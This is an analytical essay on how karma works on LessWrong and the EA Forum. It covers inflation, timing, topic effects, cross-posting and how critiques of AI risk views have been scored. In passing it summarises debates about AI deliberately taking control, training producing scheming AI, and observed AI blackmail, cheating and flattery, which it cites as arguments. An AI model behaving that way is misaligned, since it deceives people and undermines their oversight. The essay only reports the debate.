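The post's adjusted score nearly quadruples, and the other 19 posts lose a third of theirs, although no one's opinion of them has changed. Late votes may reflect lasting value, since people tend to link to posts they still find useful. But late votes carry today's heavier points, and the formula counts them as old ones. Readers can also sort the Forum by karma, which sends more of them to old posts that already have high scores.

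Dividing by the mean also ignores how widely scores vary. In a month with a mean of 10, a post with 30 karma has three times the average whether the standard deviation is 5 or 20, but it is 4 standard deviations above the mean in the first case and only 1 in the second. Measuring the distance from the monthly mean in standard deviations would help, preferably on a logarithmic scale. But no such formula can separate inflation from improvement. If posts really did get better between 2015 and 2021, the correction removes that improvement along with the effect of heavier votes.

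The EA Forum has had its own "Top (inflation-adjusted)" list. *Karma Police*, another version of Nathan Young's *Improving Karma*, compared this list with the Decade Review to get its correlation of 0.47, so any fault in the Forum's adjustment also affects that figure. Comparing posts only with others from the same year, as the LessWrong Review does, avoids most of the problem.

### Hour and day of posting

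Many authors believe that the hour of posting matters, but nobody seems to have published average karma by hour or weekday for either forum. One LessWrong member holds a post finished at 10 p.m. until the next morning so that more people will see it. Glenski and colleagues found that a fake vote on Reddit had the same effect whatever time of day they cast it, but this doesn't show whether posts published in the morning do better than posts published at night.

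On LessWrong, a post must also pass a check before it appears on the front page for everyone. If its age counts from publication, it loses rank while it waits. With the Hacker News values, a post that reaches the front page after six hours needs about 12 times as much karma as a brand-new one to rank beside it. One author who had often asked for such decisions to be reviewed guessed that classing a post as unsuitable for the front page roughly halves its final karma. Counting age from approval would be unfair in the opposite direction, because some readers choose to see unapproved posts and could vote on them during the wait, giving those posts a lead over ones approved at once.

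Authors could test whether posting time affects karma by finishing each post and then choosing its hour of publication at random. Comparing existing morning and evening posts wouldn't isolate the effect of timing, because organisations probably publish during working hours and hobbyists at night, and their posts differ in other ways too. Karma varies so much that the test would need roughly 140 posts at each hour to detect a gain of 41 percent, about as many as an author would need under each name to compare a real name with a pseudonym.

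## How topic and audience shape the score

A post's subject limits how many people can judge it, and therefore how many are likely to vote. Suppose that 50 readers know enough to follow a technical post, and 90 percent of them upvote it. Another post is easy enough for 500 readers, but only 30 percent of them upvote it. If every vote is worth one point and nobody downvotes, the scores are:

technical post: 50 × 0.9 = 45

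easy post: 500 × 0.3 = 150

The easy post gets more than three times as much karma as the technical post, even though the technical post's readers are three times as likely to like it. The technical post cannot score more than 50, however good it is.

Vote weights can close this gap if the specialists are established users. If all 45 had 1,000 karma, their ordinary votes would be worth 90 points, and the technical post would reach 150 if 15 of them cast strong votes instead (15 × 6 + 30 × 2). But if the post stays at 45 karma, it falls in the ranking sooner. With the Hacker News values, it ranks as low after 11 hours as a post with 150 karma does after a day, so the few people who could follow it also have less time to find it.

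### Community posts on the EA Forum

Lizka and Ben, the EA Forum staff members who argued that karma overrates some topics, were mainly concerned about posts on the effective altruism community itself. Members who work on animal welfare, global health or forecasting may not follow each other's research, but they all belong to the community and have opinions about it. The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all community posts, although such posts received less than a third of that year's karma. The top posts therefore poorly represented what members had voted for.

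Several replies defended the popular posts. One commenter noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked building effective altruism third among the world's most pressing problems, so a post that improves the community could be very valuable. The same commenter wanted examples of posts with too much or too little karma. Another thought specialised work belonged elsewhere, because a post on development economics would get better criticism from development economists than from students and AI researchers.

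A staff member answered that the problem would exist whatever the community cared about. A discussion of the Forum's fonts would probably attract more people than one about improving its fact-checking, because everyone sees the fonts but few people know how to improve fact-checking. This argument is stronger than the general complaint about community posts because it doesn't depend on which causes matter most. Some members try to counteract the bias. One admitted to reading mostly community posts because they take less energy, but saved almost all upvotes for technical posts.

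*EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of the Forum's 2023 posts, gives average karma by topic for topics with at least 20 posts. Stories of good things people had achieved had the highest average, followed by criticism of effective altruist organisations. Climate change and decision theory were among the ten lowest. AI safety had more posts than any other topic but less total karma than either "Community" or "Building effective altruism", so its average was lower than theirs. According to the analysis, these averages measure engagement more than approval. Posts in Japanese about effective altruism had the lowest average of all, and most of the Forum's users presumably can't read them, so a topic's average may reveal little about quality.

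None of these averages compares posts of equal quality. Lizka made a rough attempt using posts chosen for the Forum's email digest, which met a similar minimum standard. Community posts averaged about 100 karma and other posts about 80, excluding the few at the top of each issue. If the selection did hold quality equal, being about community added about 25 percent to a post's karma, a much smaller advantage than the top-ten list suggests. But one person chose the posts, sometimes included a doubtful one because it had high karma, and may have missed good posts with low karma.

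Part of community posts' advantage could come from a good position on the front page. In early 2023 the EA Forum moved these posts into a separate section. Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues (2023), in *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*, report that engagement with community posts fell by 8 percent over the following month, while engagement with the whole Forum fell by 7 percent. Community posts were still consistently among the most viewed. People apparently went looking for them, so their popularity didn't depend only on position. However, the comparison had no control group, there was a lot of community news at the time, and a commenter objected that before-and-after figures can't establish the cause.

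The Forum's staff still think that community posts have an advantage. Tremlett left nearly all of them off the hand-picked homepage in 2026, reasoning that they are easier to engage with and already get plenty of karma and comments.

### The same text on two forums

Cross-posts, which appear on both forums with a separate score on each, offer a better way to study audiences. The author and text are the same, so differences between the two scores come largely from who the readers are and when they saw the post. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, collected 189 cross-posts published between 6 March and 29 September 2025 and sorted them into six categories. The model gives each category its own multiplier:

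LessWrong karma = multiplier × EA Forum karma

| Category | Posts | LessWrong karma predicted for 100 on the EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety: risks, predictions and hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 150 |
| AI safety: advice, jobs and other practical posts | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 80 |
| Choosing between causes and maximising good | 24 | 42 |
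| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 34 |

The differences between categories are more informative than whether a figure exceeds 100, because having more voters on LessWrong would raise every category's figure. For the same EA Forum score, the model predicts 4.4 times as much LessWrong karma for a post about hypothetical AI risks as for a post about another cause. Karma therefore depends heavily on which community is voting, even when the text and author are the same.

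The size of these differences is uncertain, partly because the model has no intercept: it assumes that a post with no karma on the EA Forum gets none on LessWrong. Suppose that every cross-post really gets 20 points on LessWrong plus half its EA Forum karma, whatever its topic. The model would then give different multipliers to categories with different typical scores:

posts with 20 karma on the EA Forum: (20 + 10) / 20 = 1.5

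posts with 100 karma on the EA Forum: (20 + 50) / 100 = 0.7

The first category would seem to do twice as well on LessWrong, even though topic had no effect. Kniejski chose the model because it was easier to interpret, and acknowledged that some readers may upvote almost anything. The model explains 59.4 percent of the variance in LessWrong karma, but Kniejski cautions that this figure means little without an intercept. Statistical software usually compares models without an intercept to a prediction of zero instead of the average, which makes their fit look better.

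A single post can also change a category's result. An announcement of a video series by 80,000 Hours got 243 karma on the EA Forum and only 54 on LessWrong, and Kniejski found that removing it noticeably changed the comparison between categories. The method weights each post by the square of its EA Forum karma. If a category had 30 posts, each with 40 karma on the EA Forum and 50 on LessWrong, its multiplier would be 1.25. Adding the announcement would cut it to 0.68. The category for other causes has only 11 posts, so a single post can change its multiplier especially easily.

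Kniejski uses EA Forum karma as the measure of quality, but that karma also depends on what EA Forum readers like. A multiplier of 0.34 could mean that LessWrong undervalues posts on animal welfare and biosecurity, or that the EA Forum overvalues them. The analysis can show that the two communities differ, but not which one judges quality better. The sample includes only posts whose authors used the cross-posting feature. Authors probably cross-post what they expect both audiences to like, so the gap for a typical animal welfare post may be wider.

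LessWrong boosts rationality posts by default, which may explain part of their high figure. According to *LW Filter Tags*, the boost adds 10 karma when ranking posts, which doubles the ranking score of a post with 10 karma but raises that of a post with 100 by only a tenth. Posts about productivity and rationality may therefore get more karma on LessWrong partly because more people see them while their scores are still low.

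### Different voters, different winners

Who votes affects the result even when members judge a post more than a year later. In LessWrong's Annual Review of 2020, 211 people voted on posts they thought had made a significant intellectual contribution. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, the clear winner among all voters was the announcement of microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID-19 from everyday activities. Users with at least 1,000 karma ranked Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines first, which forecasts when AI could transform the world, and its lead was even clearer among users of the Alignment Forum.

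Almost anyone could use microCOVID in 2020, while the report mattered most to people already thinking about AI. Some members asked whether the Review should reward work like microCOVID, which was useful but perhaps not timeless. A member of LessWrong's team replied that the document explaining microCOVID's method was lasting work, and that dividing risk into units that can be added together would help with other subjects. The two groups of voters may therefore have disagreed about what counts as a contribution, as well as about each post's merits.

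The two groups of voters agreed much more about the rest of the list. Nine of the top ten posts were the same under either count, and the posts in tenth and eleventh place swapped. Some agreement was inevitable because the full electorate included the users with at least 1,000 karma. Still, changing who voted mostly changed the order of the top posts rather than which posts ranked there.

LessWrong's team also tried giving triple weight to votes from users with at least 1,000 karma, and microCOVID still won. The report might have come first instead under the steeper weighting that LessWrong introduced for the Review of 2023. Any correlation between karma and Review results therefore depends partly on how LessWrong weights voters.

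Posts on general subjects did well again the following year. In *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, the top three were essays on how common strong evidence is, on the difference between public relations and reputation, and on naming a price at which one would gladly do a favour. The first technical report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, came fourth. A dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the difficulty of alignment also reached the top ten, although *Prizes for the 2021 Review* describes it as fairly hard to read.

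### Effort, length and difficulty

If accessible posts attract more voters, authors' hardest work should sometimes score worst. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described such a case on LessWrong. Two posts about social status took him about a month of full-time work and got 71 and 36 karma, while three posts that took a few hours each got 57, 60 and 121. The quick posts took roughly a twentieth of the effort and averaged 79 karma, compared with 54 for the slow ones.

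Five posts by one author can't establish a general rule, and one of the quick posts was still new when Byrnes reported its karma. But Byrnes said the pattern was typical, because a month's work tends to produce technical detail that is dull to read, while a few hours' work produces stories, complaints and speculation. Byrnes had written the longer posts to advance a research programme and did not judge their success by karma.

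Ruby, a member of LessWrong's team, reported a similar disappointment in *Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective* (November 2025), about an event where writers publish a post every day. Ruby's series on why people reason differently got little attention, while posts Ruby considered filler, including some about motorsport, did well. But Ruby had published the series before finishing thinking it through and had barely edited it, while the motorsport posts covered things Ruby had explained many times before. The series may have scored poorly because it was less clear, not just because its subject was harder.

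Other writers' experience suggests that effort doesn't always lower karma. *Writing advice: why people like your quick bullshit takes*, by the blogger eukaryote, argues that quick posts do better because they are usually short, informal and on subjects that need little background. One commenter replied that their six high-effort LessWrong posts had 2, 44, 57, 241, 295 and 336 karma, an average of about 163, and that a low-effort post also had 163. The commenter had written the top three specifically for LessWrong's readers. They also had LessWrong in mind when writing the post with 57 karma, which made a narrow technical point about genetic fitness.

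In a reply to Ruby, one commenter said their quick posts usually scored higher than their laborious ones, but their highest-scoring post had taken a lot of work. It was about the death of their mother, a subject any reader could understand. The examples from both discussions suggest that hard work often goes with low karma because authors do that work on difficult subjects, and that working to improve an accessible post can still raise its score.

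Length is a poor measure of effort or depth, and its effect on karma may depend on the author. *Should you write longer comments?*, an analysis of LessWrong comments, found that upvotes rose almost in proportion to length for Yudkowsky and Yvain, but only slightly for the ten leading contributors of the previous month. Readers may be more willing to finish a long comment by a writer they already like, or these two may have written at length only when they had more to say. So although high-karma posts on the EA Forum are longer on average, an unknown author wouldn't necessarily gain by writing more.

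A specialised post can also be useful to very few people but matter a great deal to one of them. In 2017 eukaryote summarised an 83-page report on biosecurity, and few people noticed. A major funder in the field later approached eukaryote at an event to say how useful the summary had been, because they had wanted to know what was in the report without reading all of it. On either forum, an upvote from that funder would have added the same karma as one from any other user with the same voting power.

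## How critiques of prevailing AI risk views have been received

Many of the readers who vote on LessWrong and the EA Forum disagree with posts arguing that advanced AI is far off or unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Since at least 2012, critics have complained that these readers downvote or ignore such posts. Defenders of the forums reply that some of the highest-scoring posts on both sites attack views common there.

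### The charge against weighted votes

Yarrow Bouchard has written many EA Forum posts doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is near. In an exchange with a more popular author, Bouchard predicted that if the author argued against near-term AGI from a pseudonymous account, the posts would get much less karma for the same effort and care. Bouchard reported getting downvotes for correct statements, including giving standard machine-learning definitions and pointing out a methodological error that the research institute later acknowledged. Bouchard thinks members who downvote bad reasoning will mostly downvote conclusions they reject, because people who disagree about a controversial subject usually disagree about which arguments are sound.

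Weighted voting could strengthen this tendency. One EA Forum member argued in 2022 that the users with the most karma are the most active, and so probably the most committed to the movement's usual beliefs. Their votes add more points, so posts they agree with score higher, and the people who wrote those posts gain heavier votes in turn. The forums also hide comments with low scores, and Bouchard says the EA Forum's software stops some users with many downvotes from taking part. When critics give up and leave, the remaining voters are more alike in their views.

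A rough calculation shows how much the weights could matter. Suppose that 70 of 100 readers hold the prevailing view and 30 doubt it. Half of the readers who agree with a careful post upvote it. Of those who disagree, 30 percent upvote it for its quality and 10 percent downvote it, a net gain of 0.2 votes per reader. If every vote is worth one point:

supportive post: 70 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.2 = 41

critical post: 30 × 0.5 + 70 × 0.2 = 29

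If the majority are all established users whose votes count double and the doubters are all newcomers, the scores become 76 and 43, and the supportive post's lead grows from 41 to 77 percent. Strong votes could widen the lead further, but ordinary votes can't widen it much, because even a user with 500,000 karma adds only 2 points with one. If the doubters are as well established as everyone else, the weights don't change the lead. So weighted votes can entrench a majority, but in this example more than half of the gap comes from the majority's size.

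### Two famous critiques

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded it, and it is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute hoped to build an AI that would maximise a "Friendly" utility function, meaning a formula for what humans value. Karnofsky thought any such AI would be extremely dangerous. He also thought the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would give people information and leave the decisions to them, and he questioned whether its staff were capable of doing the job.

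The post has 316 points and 1,277 comments, while the next-highest post in LessWrong's archive that week has 61 points. It became the most upvoted article in the site's history, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had read a draft and broadly agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Muehlhauser's later *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* still defended the institute as a good use of donations.

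One member commented under Karnofsky's post that earlier critics had made similar points, but that the community had almost ignored them because they lacked his standing and their posts had stayed in the site's less prominent discussion section. Another commenter agreed that most of the points had been around for some time. Others replied that Muehlhauser had linked to plenty of earlier criticism with high scores. A post from the same week asking whether friendly AI might be trivial to build has −9 points and 58 comments. But a short pitch for taking AI risk seriously, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, got only 15 points that week, so posts on either side could get low scores.

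Defenders of LessWrong also cite *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), in which Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, responded to a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, written by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano's AI Alignment Research* recorded the post's score as 917 in March 2026, and one member recalled that it was the site's highest-scoring post for a while. But Christiano begins with the points of agreement, the first of which is that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity. An outsider would probably read the post as an argument between two very worried people. Its score shows that members will reward disagreement with Yudkowsky, but doesn't show whether they will reward a challenge to the prevailing view.

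### Three critiques and the replies to them

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questions the prevailing view. She divides the usual argument into three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably conflict with ours, and the systems will then probably get their way. She finds gaps in every step. "Goal-directed" is a vague term, and a system might have goals only in a weak sense. An AI's values might differ from ours no more than people's values differ from each other's. Humans don't dominate the planet through individual intelligence alone, so a more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily win.

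Gaps like these matter most for people who are nearly certain of disaster. To be 90 percent sure of a conclusion that needs three steps, a person must be about 97 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it. At 80 percent for each step, confidence in the conclusion falls to 51 percent. Grace still thinks it is reasonable to worry about AI, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

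Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They think an AI's values could differ from ours more than Grace allows, and they list the questions that would settle the dispute. Another reader went through the gaps Grace identified in the case for AI x-risk, looked for obstacles to each hopeful outcome, and put the risk at about 80 percent.

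The pseudonymous blogger titotal chose a narrower target. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, in which AI automates programming in 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the forecasts behind it. One complaint was that the forecasters had little justification for assuming superexponential growth, in which each doubling of AI's abilities takes less time than the last. This assumption can settle the result almost by itself. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, all the doublings together take:

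6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The curve reaches infinity after five years, no matter how weak the AI was at the start. titotal also objected that many different curves fit the few data points.

Lifland had checked the critique for errors before publication. Afterwards, Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that titotal had found a few mistakes and awarded titotal $500. They still thought that AI might well match the best human programmers at much greater speed by 2027, and that their model was the least bad one available. *The practical value of flawed models*, a longer reply, argued that being unprepared for fast progress could be worse than preparing for it unnecessarily, so people might reasonably act on short timelines even if the model was poor.

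The most far-reaching critique is by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all economically valuable work. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book compares AI training with evolution, which gave humans desires that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only an animal's genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so training should shape an AI's motives much more predictably. They add that AI misbehaviour such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, which the book presents as evidence of alien motives, is familiar from humans. They also expect developers to find and fix problems in successive versions, as engineers did with cars and planes.

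EA Forum members answered that a risk may not show up in experiments until AI is very capable, so a logical argument for it can be sound without direct evidence. A LessWrong member objected that fixing weak systems doesn't show what will happen the first time a system is strong enough to take over. Another member had replied earlier to a similar charge of unfalsifiability, arguing that if two theories predict the same events until a takeover, neither side can use those events to refute the other.

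Much of the EA Forum discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* was about money. One commenter wrote that the essay was hard to read in good faith because of its authors' business, and the comment got 18 points. Bouchard replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. A response to Bouchard about salaries in the AI industry got 37 points. A week after the essay appeared on the Forum, Bouchard counted only one comment that addressed its substance.

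### The scores side by side

Three more well-known critiques belong in the comparison. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump* (2023), Nuño Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning built on imperfect concepts. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) argues that human values are simpler than Yudkowsky thinks and that present training methods can teach them to an AI. Nora Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) disputes the claim that training will probably produce a scheming AI because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. They answer that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks memorise their training data and fail on anything new. Far more networks do that than generalise, but in practice training finds the ones that generalise.

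The LessWrong scores date from April 2025 for Pope, March 2026 for Christiano and June 2026 for titotal. The EA Forum scores date from September 2026, and most come from the forum's *AI risk skepticism* page, which collects posts on the subject. A dash marks a missing score.

| Critique | Posted | Author's standing | What it disputes | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | May 2012 | Head of a charity evaluator | The Singularity Institute's plan and competence | 316 | — |
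| Christiano | June 2022 | Leading alignment researcher | Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom | 917 | — |
| Grace | October 2022 | Head of an AI research group | Each step of the basic case | — | 287 |
| Sempere | January 2023 | Forecaster, well known on the Forum | Very high estimates of the risk | — | 442 |
| Pope | March 2023 | Alignment researcher | That alignment is very hard | 359 | 166 |
| Belrose and Pope | February 2024 | AI researchers | That AI will probably scheme | 101 | 84 |
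| titotal | June 2025 | Pseudonymous blogger | One set of timeline models | 376 | 286 |
| Barnett and colleagues | November 2025 | Founders of an AI company | That the case for doom has evidence behind it | — | 108 |

Barnett and colleagues first published their essay on their company's website. Vasco Grilo posted it on the EA Forum two months later at Bouchard's suggestion. A LessWrong member noted that nobody seemed to have shared it there. A critique can therefore receive no karma on a forum simply because nobody posts it.

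Annual Review results add little evidence. Karnofsky's post is too old to have been included, and Christiano's and Pope's each received at least one written review. titotal's chess experiment, on whether a cleverer player can overcome a large material disadvantage, was one of the high-karma posts that finished near the bottom of the Review of 2023. The original voters were more generous to this sceptical author than the reviewers were.

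### What the scores followed

Author standing can't be the whole explanation. In ten weeks in the spring of 2023, six of titotal's posts on LessWrong earned 152, 9, 5, 36, 90 and 327 points, according to GreaterWrong, an independent site for reading LessWrong. titotal's reputation can't have risen and fallen that quickly. The two highest scores went to posts on a definite question, the chess experiment and one on whether a superintelligence could work out general relativity by watching an apple fall. The two lowest went to general arguments that future AI won't be a fanatical maximiser and that it may consist of many specialised systems. Those two posts scored higher on the EA Forum, with 43 and 31 points.

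Two EA Forum posts allow a closer comparison. In April 2025 Bouchard predicted that there would be no AGI on 1 January 2030, and got 46 points. James Fodor's *Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030*, posted less than four weeks later, got 134. Readers were evidently willing to upvote doubts about AGI by 2030. Fodor's post was three times as long, and he had been criticising AI risk arguments on the Forum since 2018, so quality, length and reputation could each account for some of the difference.

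Harshly worded critiques can also be well received. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title. The critique is still titotal's highest-scoring post on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, though, some of the best-received sceptical posts have very modest titles. Sempere's title includes the word "braindump", and *How I failed to form views on AI safety* has 213 points.

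Tone may matter more when the argument is weak. In the 2012 discussion, one member argued that LessWrong users treat good dissent fairly but apply a double standard to poor arguments, downvoting those they disagree with and upvoting those they like. Another member, who regularly criticised popular ideas on the site, said these criticisms usually got upvotes. They thought that most people who complained of downvotes for unpopular opinions had argued badly or been rude. But they also pointed to two comments of similar quality and rudeness, on opposite sides of a dispute, that scored +10 and −7. If this pattern is typical, well-known critiques are a poor test for bias because most of them are good.

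Technical detail, or at least length, seems to help critiques earn karma. Among 165 posts on the EA Forum's page, the 20 with at least 100 karma had a median reading time of at least 16 minutes, while the 29 below 10 karma had a median of 4 minutes. In July 2026 Oscar Davies published two criticisms of *AI 2027* that took two to three minutes to read and scored 0 and −2. titotal's critique of the same scenario took 40 minutes and scored 286. However, the scenario was more than a year old when Davies posted, and readers may have tired of it. High-karma posts on the EA Forum are also longer in general, so critics may face the same demand for length as everybody else. Some long critiques still score low, such as Fodor's 24-minute argument that benchmarks are a poor measure of AI reasoning, which got 12 points.

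In the table, posts further from the prevailing view generally scored lower. Posts by Christiano, Sempere, Grace and titotal disputed how certain or how soon a catastrophe is, and all scored at least 286. Posts that call the case for doom baseless or deny that AGI is coming soon mostly scored lower. The main exception is Pope's post, which scored 359 on LessWrong. But Pope already had two posts on how humans acquire their values with more than 200 points each, so members knew Pope as a contributor to alignment research.

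The comments suggest that readers argue with critics further from the prevailing views instead of ignoring them. titotal's *AI 2027* critique has one LessWrong comment for every nine points of karma, and Grace's has one EA Forum comment for every twelve. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* has almost one comment per point, and Belrose and Pope's post has nearly two on LessWrong. Ten posts by Bouchard on the EA Forum scored between 8 and 56, with a median of 17.5. Together they received 238 points and 221 comments, some of which are Bouchard's own replies. Bouchard estimated that three of the last five people to have a long exchange with them had changed their minds in some significant way. Karma therefore understates the attention such posts get, and perhaps their influence.

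Forum members may also have good reasons for giving little karma to posts that reopen basic questions. In 2023, a LessWrong member asked how likely the site was to be totally wrong about AI. Another replied that whether AI would have little impact by 2100 was a settled question, like theism, and that people working on hard problems need somewhere to take the basics for granted. A third member agreed with the answer but strongly downvoted the reply for its tone. The need to take the basics for granted is a reasonable defence of low scores on a specialist site whose readers have heard the basic objections many times, but it is a weaker one if outsiders take the scores as evidence that the objections were bad.

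### Why the famous cases prove little

People remember the critiques that did well, so a list of them can't show how critiques usually do. Suppose that readers give critical posts only half the karma of equally good supportive ones. Let supportive posts have a median of 40 points and critical posts a median of 20, with scores in both groups varying by a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. The share of posts above 300 would be:

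supportive posts: 2.6 percent

critical posts: 0.5 percent

Even with the karma penalty for criticism, about five out of 1,000 critical posts would still pass 300 karma, which is enough for an impressive list. Without the penalty, about 26 would have passed, but nobody can identify the other 21.

A list of critiques with low scores proves little about whether critics are treated unfairly, because most posts get low scores. In January 2026 the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell published *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, which supports the prevailing concern, and it got 13 points on the EA Forum. In the same month *Beware of non evidence based argumentation*, which accuses AI risk advocates of relying on stories and improvised models, got 16.

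The 165 posts on the EA Forum's page are a better starting point because they include posts that scored poorly. The median score is 33, and eight posts scored zero or below, including *AGI Isn't Close*, a 2022 prize competition entry with a score of −8. But the page mixes critiques with replies to critiques, surveys and links to articles elsewhere, and it probably omits obscure posts that nobody labelled. Most importantly, the median of 33 is hard to interpret without the median for supportive posts of the same quality.

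A fair test would collect every critical post from a fixed period, including those not labelled as critiques. Researchers would match each one with a supportive post from the same forum and month that was similar in length, difficulty and author record. They would treat link posts separately from original posts. Raters would score the reasoning in each post without seeing its author, karma or comments. The raters should come from both sides of the debate and state their own views, so that the researchers can check whether agreement affects the ratings. The researchers would then compare karma within pairs whose posts received similar ratings.

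The ratings are essential because critical posts may be worse on average for reasons unrelated to whether the critics are right. In *Motivation gaps* (2024), titotal argues that people who believe in a cause will spend years developing the case for it, while those who find it unconvincing usually have better things to do than write a careful rebuttal. titotal adds that the critics who do write are often hostile for some other reason. If titotal is right, critical posts would get less karma even from fair voters.

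Unless matching makes karma vary less, the test would need about 35 pairs to detect a penalty that halves karma and about 140 to detect a loss of 29 percent, similar to the number of posts the pseudonym test needs under each name. The EA Forum probably has enough critical posts for the smaller test, and both forums together might have enough for the larger one. The researchers should also compare ranks, so that they can include posts with zero or negative karma. They should analyse well-argued and badly argued pairs separately, because the double standard described in 2012 would appear mainly in the badly argued ones.

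Language models can do the rating with little human effort. *EA Forum cards* took the 30 users with the most karma, sampled up to ten posts from each and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score every post on 41 qualities, including tone, stance and quality. But sampling only high-karma users would leave out most of the critics in question. Human raters would also need to check a sample of the model's scores.

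Comparing existing posts misses the critiques that people never wrote. Bouchard has wondered whether to keep posting given the hostile replies, and another EA Forum member said that the karma system had driven them away. If downvotes mainly discourage weaker critics, the remaining critical posts will be better than average and may score well even though the system penalizes dissent. Researchers could ask former members why they left, though those who left over karma may be the most willing to answer.

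### Checking the critics' forecasts

Voters may also downvote a post because they think it is wrong, and they will sometimes be right. Predictions about the pace of AI are the easiest claims to check. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost every group had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) missed by the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

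Progress on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 counts against critics who expected AI to stall. In May 2025 Bouchard reported that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 3 percent on the test, compared with 60 percent for the average person. The post got 16 karma. Its figures were correct, but the gap closed within about 18 months. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes results from the test's organisers in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent. Anyone who withheld an upvote in 2025 because they expected such limits to be temporary was right in this case. The forecast that there will be no AGI at the start of 2030 still has three years left.

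titotal's critique is harder to score because it offered no rival date. A badly built model can still produce a good forecast. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That makes *AI 2027*'s date for automated programming look less far-fetched than it did when titotal wrote. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. Neither result shows whether *AI 2027*'s assumption of superexponential growth was justified, which was titotal's main question.

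Fast progress doesn't refute Grace, Pope or Barnett and colleagues either, because they argue about what advanced AI will do rather than when it will arrive. The closest thing to a dated test of that question is Grilo's June 2024 bet of €10,000 that AI will not have killed everyone by the end of 2027. The post announcing the bet has 202 points. Even if Grilo wins, the result will count only against people who expected extinction by then, and most people who worry about AI risk never predicted it that early.

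## Author-blind voting and other proposed tests and remedies

A fair comparison of critical and supportive posts needs raters who can't see who wrote them. Ordinary voters could also vote without seeing the author's name. LessWrong members have experimented with this author-blind voting since the site's early days, but only readers who chose to hide names have done it.

### Ways to hide a name

The first tool was the "anti-kibitzer", a small program that a LessWrong member wrote for the Firefox browser. (A kibitzer is an onlooker who offers unwanted comments.) It hid names and scores on every page until the reader pressed a button. Its creator soon found that some comments they had taken for Yudkowsky's were by other people, and that some good arguments came from members they had dismissed as trolls. LessWrong later added the tool to its preferences page, but the option disappeared when the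 site moved to new software.

In 2020 the same member wrote a replacement, *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer*. It covers names with bars of different colours and lengths, so readers can still follow who is replying to whom. One user found that the front page showed names and scores for about three seconds before the bars appeared. Another pointed out that the order of the comments revealed which had the most votes. A separate pair of scripts hid names and scores on LessWrong and the EA Forum. GreaterWrong, the independent reading site, has an eye icon that hides names and scores on its versions of both forums and gives each person on a page an arbitrary letter.

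Some of these tools have stopped working, including the original Firefox script, which doesn't run on the current LessWrong. Its replacement worked in May 2020, but such scripts depend on how the page is built, so a redesign can break them. In June 2022 one member was using a LessWrong script on the EA Forum after changing only the web address in it, but this may no longer work now that the two sites have separate code. The safest choice in 2026 is probably LessWrong's own account setting, which hides usernames until the reader hovers over them. TurnTrout, a LessWrong member, describes it in *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*. EA Forum members have asked for a built-in version, and others usually direct them to GreaterWrong.

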